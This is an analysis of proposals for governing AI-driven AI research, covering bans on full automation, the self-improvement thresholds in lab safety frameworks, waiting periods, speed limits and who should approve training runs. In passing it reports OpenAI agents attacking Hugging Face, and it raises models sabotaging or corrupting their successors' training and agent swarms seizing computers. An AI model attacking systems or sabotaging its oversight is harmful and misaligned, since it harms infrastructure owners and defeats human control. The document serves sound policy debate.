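Advocates of a ban also argue that developers should have to prove full automation is safe, and that nobody can yet do so. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them go further. Casar added that letting companies set rules based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Wiblin wants Congress to question Anthropic under oath about what evidence it has that more recursive self-improvement is safe.

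Critics could reply that the standard is impossible to meet because nobody can prove that a new technology is harmless before using it. Tests of today's models reveal little about the models their successors will build. A ban might also stop research that might eventually make automated research safe, such as the weak-supervision experiment that Anthropic gave to its Claude agents.

The second point is stronger, but it does not rule out a narrow ban. People had set the problem for those agents, so a ban on full automation would have allowed the experiment. The Sanders and Casar pause is more of a problem because it would forbid safety researchers from fine-tuning the largest models, the ones they most need to study.

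If the standard of proof is impossible to meet, a regulator could accept weaker evidence. It might ask a developer to show that its monitors catch deliberate sabotage and that its staff can explain how the new model came about. Khanna's bill would leave this decision to the new agency. If the agency never settled on a test, a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

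This premise supports only a temporary ban, since it depends on what people cannot yet show. To defend a permanent ban, advocates would have to argue either that no evidence could ever be good enough or that humanity should not build superintelligence even if it could do so safely. The second is a moral position that better safety research would not refute.

### Whether a bright line would hold

Even people who accept all of this might prefer limits that tighten gradually. The argument for a flat ban is that graduated limits tend to loosen over time. When a rule permits some automation, a company under pressure can always ask for slightly more, and each request looks reasonable next to the last. Developers have already loosened some of their own graduated pledges. A breach of a total ban is harder to present as a small adjustment.

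A flat ban may also be easier for rivals to agree on, because they don't have to negotiate an acceptable amount or compare their models' scores. Khanna thinks China has its own reason to agree. He told NBC that it doesn't want to lose control of its models either, and that self-improving AI is a bigger risk to a more closed society. In June, Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance", citing Elon Musk as someone who would never slow down. By late September, the Associated Press was listing Musk among the technology leaders calling for more government oversight. This suggests that predictions about what rivals will never agree to can go out of date quickly, though it doesn't show that Musk would accept a ban.

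The weakness of the argument is that "full automation" is not a very clear line, since a company could evade the ban by keeping one token human step. A ban would be harder to evade if it required people to choose the research directions and the tests of success. Countries would then have a longer rule to negotiate, but agreeing on it would still be simpler than agreeing on a scale of capability.

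A ban that applies only at full automation might also come too late. If people still did 5% of the original work and AI did the rest almost instantly, Amdahl's law implies that research could go up to 20 times as fast, because the human share would take as long as before. If people did 1%, the limit would be 100 times. Most of the danger from speed could therefore arrive while a company was still obeying the ban. People could also lose their understanding of the research well before it was fully automated.

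The same arithmetic gives some reason to keep the line at full automation. As long as people do a share of the work that AI cannot skip, their pace limits the whole process. Removing them lifts that limit and leaves no people in the process who might refuse to continue. But a company that had automated 99% of its research could cross the line within days, so a regulator that began watching only at the line would probably be too late to stop it.

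The clause on precursor characteristics is meant to solve this by moving the line earlier. But an earlier line forbids more ordinary work, and a ban that covers most coding agents would soon need exceptions. A narrow ban is easier to defend, but it has to come with requirements that start well before full automation.

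## Graduated limits in developers' safety frameworks

Frontier developers' own safety frameworks already include requirements that start before full automation. They set graduated limits that tighten as a model becomes more capable. The developer measures what a model can do, compares the result with a threshold it published earlier, and either applies the safeguard attached to that threshold or stops.

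Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives a worked example. It sets the danger threshold at AI that makes a developer's software progress three times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2023. Software progress covers every gain that doesn't come from more computing power, such as better algorithms or data. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halved every twelve months in that period, it would halve every four months at the threshold, falling eightfold each year instead of twofold. Forethought thinks this would probably take AI that can automate more than 75% of research tasks. That fits Amdahl's law, under which doing 75% of the work instantly makes the whole process at most four times as fast.

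If a developer waited for the threefold mark, it might be moving too fast to respond, so it pauses earlier, when three years' worth of progress happens in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The developer checks every two months, and the long window makes a lucky run of discoveries less likely to trigger a pause. A new model might push the pace straight past double, so the developer also tests whether each model can do a set of research tasks, perhaps ten, on its own. After either warning, work continues only with strong safeguards, including security that could keep out a hostile state, monitoring that stops a misaligned model from corrupting its successor's training, and an outside body's approval for the biggest decisions.

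### The thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks self-improvement alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement when its effect, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet a stated security standard.

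Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. It meets this threshold if it works as a research agent that outperforms human scientists, or if, for several months, it produces each new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

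OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator, and the lag is long. If "several months" means four, the company would make as much progress as it would in 20 months at the 2024 pace, or about four generations of models, before it met the test. The other sign, a superhuman research scientist, should come earlier, but OpenAI doesn't define it well. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI gives no criterion for it, and that models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

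Anthropic has a lower threshold with milder consequences. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, a model crosses the AI research threshold in either of two cases. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that overall AI capabilities improve at twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. The second case also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

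"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would make that an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). By the same arithmetic, a fivefold rate like the one in OpenAI's test would give a gain of about 59,000-fold (9^5) if it lasted a whole year.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold obliges the company to get an outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also plans stronger security and a complete log of critical AI development. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself stop any work, and Anthropic commits to delaying its work only in certain competitive situations.

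Google DeepMind set two thresholds in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised. A model would reach one if it substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, and the other if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Developer | Lower AI research threshold | Higher AI research threshold | What the higher one triggers |
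|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Like giving every researcher a strong engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Superhuman research agent, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Could replace all research staff, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due to automation | Outside review of a heavily redacted risk report; delay in some competitive situations |
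| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate | Full automation of any team that improves AI | Stronger security |

OpenAI has not claimed to have reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement. In September 2026 it described fully autonomous recursive self-improvement as not yet possible, according to *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced that month sounds much like the engineering assistant in the High threshold.

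Anthropic last made a clear finding in February 2026, when it still used an older threshold for the ability to fully automate entry-level research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

METR's October assessment suggests that Anthropic is now close to its current threshold. METR estimated a doubling, mostly due to AI, which would roughly satisfy both parts of Anthropic's doubling test. Anthropic could still reasonably argue that it is below the threshold, because METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 instead of 2. The same doubling would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test.

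Anthropic's test also misses an important case, in which AI does more and more of the research but the overall pace of progress stays constant because gains from other sources are drying up. In July, Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would be without AI, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. This reasoning makes sense for the danger of speed, but people could also lose their understanding of the research in the meantime, and the test for replacing all research staff would be met only at the end of that process. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

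### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy (September 2023) to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

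Anthropic now separates what it plans to do as a company from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, once AI research is automated, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

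Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

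Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

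Neither commitment applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation most people worry about and probably the most likely one. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but regulators and rivals can't rely on that as they could on a promise.

Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for the automation of entry-level research. It took effect two weeks after Anthropic said that such automation was getting harder to rule out. The new policy is stricter in other ways. It adds regular public risk reports and asks for a strong argument against sabotage wherever AI systems have the access and skill to attempt it. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained. Even so, the timing looks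 bad, because the system is supposed to tighten as models approach each threshold.

OpenAI loosened its framework too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, the company said it would consider releasing one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that outside evaluators, rather than developers, should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because developers have enormous commercial reasons to continue. It notes that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for self-improvement. Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which safety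 arguments are good enough.

### OpenAI's proposals for shared standards

OpenAI responded to the same competitive problem by calling for common rules. In September 2026 it said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until they can do it safely, Amar Ujala reports. It warned that without enough care, people could lose practical control of AI development and be unable to oversee research they didn't fully understand. It proposed international technical standards for frontier models and the companies that develop them, building on the work of national AI safety institutes. The standards would include a way to weigh the benefits and risks of systems that can do automated research.

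This is close in principle to the red line Bengio wants, but it makes a weaker rule because OpenAI did not say who would decide when the work had become safe.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave more detail in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. A developer could do that with a safety case for each training run, much as the scientists' Venice statement suggested. Altman and Brockman also want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models have become more capable. Anews' *OpenAI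 proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier, in which he asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

The proposed metric is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

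Perplexity has some advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can measure it while a model is still training, it changes smoothly, and, unlike a benchmark, it doesn't run out of difficult questions. But Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's own code.

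The second weakness matters more for a limit on automated research. Better prompts and tools can improve an agent, as in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, without changing how well its model predicts text. A company could therefore make its agents much better researchers without crossing a perplexity threshold. Perplexity might help to decide which models need close attention, but it can't measure how much of the research people still do. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do.

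### Graduated limits and red lines compared

Graduated limits should fit the risk better than red lines because they can start early and become stricter as the danger grows. But the existing thresholds for AI research mostly measure speed or the ability to replace staff, not whether people still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far they have automated their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit. Better thresholds could fix this. A red line against removing people from the process already addresses human control directly, though it does not limit speed.

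Red lines may be more predictable than graduated limits. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, experts who had read OpenAI's published framework disagreed about whether the company had passed its Critical threshold for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Fortune also reported the view that, to reach the threshold, a model might have to exploit a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

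OpenAI then reached the threshold with a different model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking skill. In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had classified the model as Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The threshold had some effect, but a reader of the 2025 framework could not have predicted what OpenAI would do, because the framework did not specify the safeguards for Critical models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized this gap when the framework came out.

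People can predict how a red line will apply only if its terms are clear, and "self-improvement" is as vague as "superhuman". A rule requiring a named person to approve each research direction would be much easier to apply than a red line that uses either term.

Company frameworks have a poor record on erosion. Anthropic has added, split, replaced or reworded its AI research threshold five times since October 2024. Some of these changes corrected mistakes that would have remained if nobody could revise the threshold. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of its researchers, which would be much easier to reach.

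This record is weaker evidence for red lines than it first appears. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was fairly close to a flat rule, and a single revision removed it. The pledge and the graduated thresholds were both easy to weaken because the company bound by them could also rewrite them. A graduated limit in law might last longer than a red line in a company policy. If both were laws, the red line would still have an advantage, because people notice when a legislature repeals a ban but may not notice when a regulator moves a threshold from 2 to 2.5.

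If the risk proves small, a graduated limit should hold back less useful work than a ban on full automation, because a developer that shows its work is safe may continue. It still burdens developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, and OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluation set it back against competitors. A graduated limit imposes such burdens from the first step, whereas a ban imposes little burden until full automation is possible and could then impose a far greater one.

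### Steps that end in a prohibition

The two kinds of rule can be combined, with graduated steps for the years before full automation and a red line at the end. OpenAI's framework already has this shape on paper, but OpenAI measures its own models and ends the halt itself by specifying safeguards. A stronger version might have four steps, with these numbers as illustrations:

1. When AI leads a tenth of a developer's research, the developer reports its rate of progress and its degree of automation to a regulator every two months.
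2. When it can no longer show that progress is below twice the baseline rate, it starts no larger training run until an outside assessor has accepted a safety case and the staff responsible have passed comprehension audits.
3. When it can no longer show that progress is below three times the baseline, it also keeps to a speed limit, set at the fastest pace at which its testing and outside review can keep up.
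4. However fast or slow the work is, AI systems may not choose the research directions, set the tests of success and train a successor without human approval. No safety case lifts this prohibition, and only a change in the law can.

By its own index, Anthropic would have reached the first step between February and August 2026. If Anthropic had to prove that progress had not doubled, the second step would also apply, because METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. If a regulator had to prove that progress had doubled, the same evidence would probably not be enough. OpenAI used the stricter standard, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, for Astra in August, when it acted because it could not rule out a Critical capability.

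If the burden of proof were on the developer, the third step might also apply, since METR's range extends to three. That would be harsh on a company whose true figure was 1.3, but it would give developers a strong reason to pay for better measurements and to let outsiders publish them in full.

The regulator would need to adjust the middle steps as the measurements improved, but it should not be able to adjust the last one. The last step doesn't depend on a measurement of speed, so there is less reason to revise it regularly. Developers could then argue about numbers every year without reopening the question of whether people have to be involved.

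## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

Under a waiting period, for a fixed time after training a new frontier model, the developer may not use it to make future models more capable. This limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Even a strict rule requiring human approval doesn't do that, because a developer whose staff properly reviewed every training run could still get through several generations in a year, with each model starting work on the next as soon as it was ready. Once the waiting period ends, the model may do any kind of research, including work that a ban on full automation would forbid.

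To enforce a waiting period, a regulator doesn't have to decide how much automation is too much. It needs to know only when training ended and what the model did afterwards. But a waiting period alone would allow full recursive self-improvement, as long as the required time passed before each model built the next. It also gives people time to examine a model but doesn't require anyone to do so. For both reasons, it makes more sense alongside an approval rule than in place of one.

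### Development speed limits

Forethought proposed a more general limit in March 2025. A developer would work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its current processes, and commit to going no faster. Very fast progress can defeat other safeguards. Tests go out of date sooner, outside overseers have less time for each decision, and employees who see the company breaking its own policy may not be able to speak up in time. A published limit would also reassure rivals that the developer wasn't about to leap ahead, so they would feel less pressure to rush.

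Forethought considered this a lower priority than security, monitoring and outside oversight. It allowed a developer to exceed the limit if the developer would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or to write a new policy with a higher limit.

A limit of this kind requires someone to measure the speed of progress, and METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic shows how hard that is. A waiting period requires only keeping track of time, but it is a cruder tool. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. A waiting period affects that timing only indirectly, by lengthening the gap between one model and the next.

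### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, first argued for slowing down in September 2026. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over much of the internet's computers.

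Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because people could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would use the time to fix weak monitoring and test environments, improve alignment and testing, and study what happens inside models, according to NDTV Profit.

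His main proposal in September was a checkpoint. Once a model reached a defined capability threshold, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. He also mentioned limiting the use of AI to improve AI but, according to NDTV Profit, thought such limits might be easier to evade than tests of a model's behaviour.

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed such a control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five principles. One of them is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He sees self-improvement as a spectrum from routine tasks, such as writing code to filter data, to this full form, and he offers the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between them.

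The law would set the wait at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During the wait, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He also kept the checkpoints as a separate principle. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says that Amodei prefers them to a cap on research computing power because they give companies a reason to build safer technology.

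Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. It will not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research meant to make future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and the company may lengthen the wait over time, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei argues that even this limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation, The Straits Times reports.

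The 14-day waiting period may delay Anthropic by less than 14 days, because it starts when training ends and the company has to test a model before letting its researchers use it anyway. If those tests took ten days, the waiting period would add only four.

Amodei described several other delays in the same essay, and some reports conflated them. Johnson, for example, writes that the six-week delay applied to a model's release, but it applied to the start of pretraining. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes between them.

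| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Capability research by a newly trained frontier model | 14 days after training |
| Pretraining delay | The first long training run for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| Limited internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened controls |

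The pretraining delay is three times as long as the wait, but it happens only once, while the wait would recur with every frontier model. Existing models can also keep working on the design of the next one during the delay. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

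### What a delay does to self-improvement

The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* helps explain what a waiting period can and can't achieve. It starts with the gain from better AI, which is how much an improvement would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Only a fraction of that gain is realized, because some AI-generated ideas fail their tests or never make it into a successor. That fraction speeds up research only after a delay, when the successor is ready. Meanwhile, further progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

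A "reproduction number", much like the one for a disease, equals the gain multiplied by the surviving fraction, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. Suppose one step of improvement could make later research 20% more productive, half of this gain survives, and the step leaves further progress 8% harder. The reproduction number is then (20 × 0.5) / 8 = 1.25. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

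The delay determines how quickly the growth happens, though it doesn't appear in that calculation. When research is otherwise very fast, the effect of an improvement multiplies by the reproduction number about once per delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of half a year, an early advantage would quadruple in a year. A waiting period that added 14 days to the delay would reduce that growth to about 3.6-fold, and one that added 60 days would reduce it to about 2.8-fold.

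A waiting period would therefore slow a self-amplifying process but not end it. To end it, a rule would have to reduce the gain or the fraction that survives. Human review might do this, since people can become a bottleneck as the amount of AI-generated work grows. But the fraction can stay high even with a lot of human involvement if people evaluate and integrate the work efficiently.

The reproduction number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and extra money or computing power can produce fast progress without any self-amplification. This is an argument for imposing the waiting period early instead of waiting until progress visibly accelerates.

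Developers also copy ideas, share software and hire each other's staff, so the industry as a whole can be above 1 even if every company is below it. In one scenario, three companies that are each below 1 exchange improvements freely and get from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for more secretive companies that put in 25% more research effort. A waiting period at Anthropic alone would not slow the improvements that reach it from elsewhere.

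All of these figures depend on assumed values that nobody has measured. Changing only the assumed gain moves the time from human-level AI to superintelligence from about 53 years to less than half a year. Self-amplification could also be temporary, because progress may eventually get harder faster than AI can compensate. The model is useful for showing which quantities a rule would change, but not for deciding how long a wait should be.

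### How much a wait would slow progress

A simpler calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose each generation of model takes *T* days to develop and the wait adds *w* days. If generations follow strictly in sequence, and all of the improvement comes from work by the newest model, the daily rate of improvement falls to *T*/(*T* + *w*) of what it was.

In the last column of the table, one of those assumptions no longer applies, and the previous model continues the research during the wait at half the speed of the new one.

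| Wait | Slowdown with 90-day generations | Slowdown with 30-day generations | Slowdown with 90-day generations, if the previous model keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 32% | 7% |
| 60 days | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 90 days | 50% | 75% | 33% |

A waiting period has the advantage of slowing progress only a little while each generation takes a long time to build, and more as the cycle speeds up. If generations are sequential, it also limits how many can be built in a year. A 60-day wait allows about six, however quickly AI can build them, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26.

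The last column is probably closer to what would happen. If the previous model works at a fraction *f* of the new one's speed, a wait of *w* days adds only (1 − *f*) × *w* days, as long as the previous model can't finish the next generation during the wait. At 80% of the speed, waits of 14, 60 and 90 days would slow 90-day generations by only 3%, 12% and 17%. A company therefore loses less time by leaving a new model idle when that model is only slightly better at research than its predecessor.

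Overlapping projects weaken the effect further. A large training run can take weeks or months, so a developer could let the wait pass during the next run. Or it could stagger two projects so that one model had always finished its wait when another was starting. Staff could also use the wait to prepare experiments for the new model to run on the first day it was allowed.

The first two columns therefore show close to the most that a wait could achieve through delay alone. A wait could achieve more if people used the time to find faults. For example, a test that revealed sabotage on day 40 might lead a developer to hold the model back for months, which the calculation doesn't include.

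### Which models and which research

Neither the legal proposal nor Anthropic's pledge, as worded, defines which models have to wait. A developer could divide one large advance into several small ones and argue that none had "significantly greater capabilities" than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor. Under Anthropic's pledge, the waiting period also begins only after training, so it is unclear whether an unfinished version of a model could help with research while training continues.

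Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, would be a poor trigger for a waiting period by itself. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining, so a trigger based on perplexity would have missed it.

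The exemption for safety research is harder to define. It makes sense because a new model may be the best available tool for finding its own faults, and keeping it idle could waste the time the wait is supposed to provide. But much safety research also makes models more capable. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, and these improvements could easily make the next model better at research as well. Anthropic is also using Claude to write replacements for outside software for security reasons, and its capability researchers may well use the replacements.

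Forethought suggested that developers commit at least twice as much of the computing power used to run their models internally to alignment work as to capabilities work. It was less sure of this measure than of any other it proposed, partly because the two kinds of work might be hard to separate.

A rule could instead let a new model do any safety work during the wait, but bar the developer from using the resulting code, data or methods in another frontier model until the wait ended. This would be easier to apply than a test of the researchers' intentions, but it would delay some real safety improvements. Everything the model had produced would also become available at once when the wait ended, so a 14-day wait might delay the next model very little.

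### Whether the wait is long enough

Much of the criticism is that Amodei has asked for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's ability to stop it. Six 14-day waiting periods would then delay that point by 84 days, but only if no progress happened during them. If the previous model kept working at half speed, the delay would shrink to 42 days.

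By the same arithmetic, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half, roughly the lower part of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said would make a large difference. If the previous model kept working, the wait would add six to nine months. By his standard, 60 to 90 days might be just about enough under generous assumptions, and 14 days is far too short.

Amodei calls the 14-day waiting period "a first small step". It does very little to slow development, but it may be useful as a trial. Anthropic could learn how to keep a model away from capability research and which exemptions cause trouble, and a later law could draw on those lessons.

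Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally, and preferably give up the project. Amodei maintains that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI would bring great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out if it weren't.

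Greg Casar, who sponsored the House bill to ban superintelligence, rejects the whole approach. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, and he called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A longer wait wouldn't resolve his objection, which is to what developers would eventually build. More than 100 protesters had also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

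Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes the more specific complaint that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reports. This seems a little too strong, because a 60-day wait would limit strictly sequential development to six generations a year. But it wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be, and a company might respond to a long wait by making each step larger. Ruling out a dramatic acceleration would also require a limit on the size of each step, such as Amodei's checkpoints.

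Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that checkpoints would work. They argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time could give companies a "stamp of approval" while they carry on dangerously. A waiting period is less open to this objection because it applies to every significantly more capable model, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. The objection still applies when the wait ends, because the model may then start work even if 90 days of testing have taught people very little.

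### Whether it serves Anthropic

Some in the industry think Amodei has asked for too much, and in his own interest. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with "armies of lawyers" let the established developers shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. The second point is fair, since an agency that could extend the wait substantially could also favour one company over another.

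The first objection is weaker when applied to the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up well behind them could use its newest model immediately to help build the next one, while Anthropic would have to wait. The framework's audits and risk assessments are more likely than the wait to burden a newcomer that catches up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. An incumbent mainly seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite.

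Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says the company has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he suggests writing the federal bill the essay describes and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

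## Who should hold the authority to approve

Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a fixed date, human approval depends on someone's judgement of the model, so lawmakers have to decide whose. They could choose a named officer in the company, its board, its internal evaluators, licensed auditors, a national agency, a court or an international body.

These bodies could also hold different powers. Work might need one body's permission before it starts, while another body might only be able to stop work already under way or publish an opinion about it. Frontier developers in the United States currently approve their own work. The table compares the candidates as if each had the sole power to approve.

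| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Independence | Speed | Public legitimacy | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named company officer | Very high | Very low | Hours or days | Very low | Can approve whatever the company wants |
| Company board | Moderate, mostly second-hand | Low | Days or weeks | Low | Can put profit first |
| Embedded evaluators | High, within the access they get | Moderate, since the company lets them in | Days or weeks | Low to moderate | Can go easy on the company to keep their access, or leak its secrets |
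| Licensed auditors | Moderate to high | Depends on who picks and pays them | Weeks | Moderate | Can win clients by being lenient |
| National agency | Low at first | High from companies, lower from the president | Weeks to years | High | Can favour one company or serve political ends |
| Court | Low; relies on expert witnesses | High | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | High | Small, since it decides only the cases others bring |
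| International body | Low at first | High from companies, low from powerful states | Months or years | High if the main powers join | States can obstruct rivals or learn their secrets |

The bodies with the best claim to decide for the public know less about a training run than the company's own staff and the outsiders who can see only what the company permits.

### The company's officer and board

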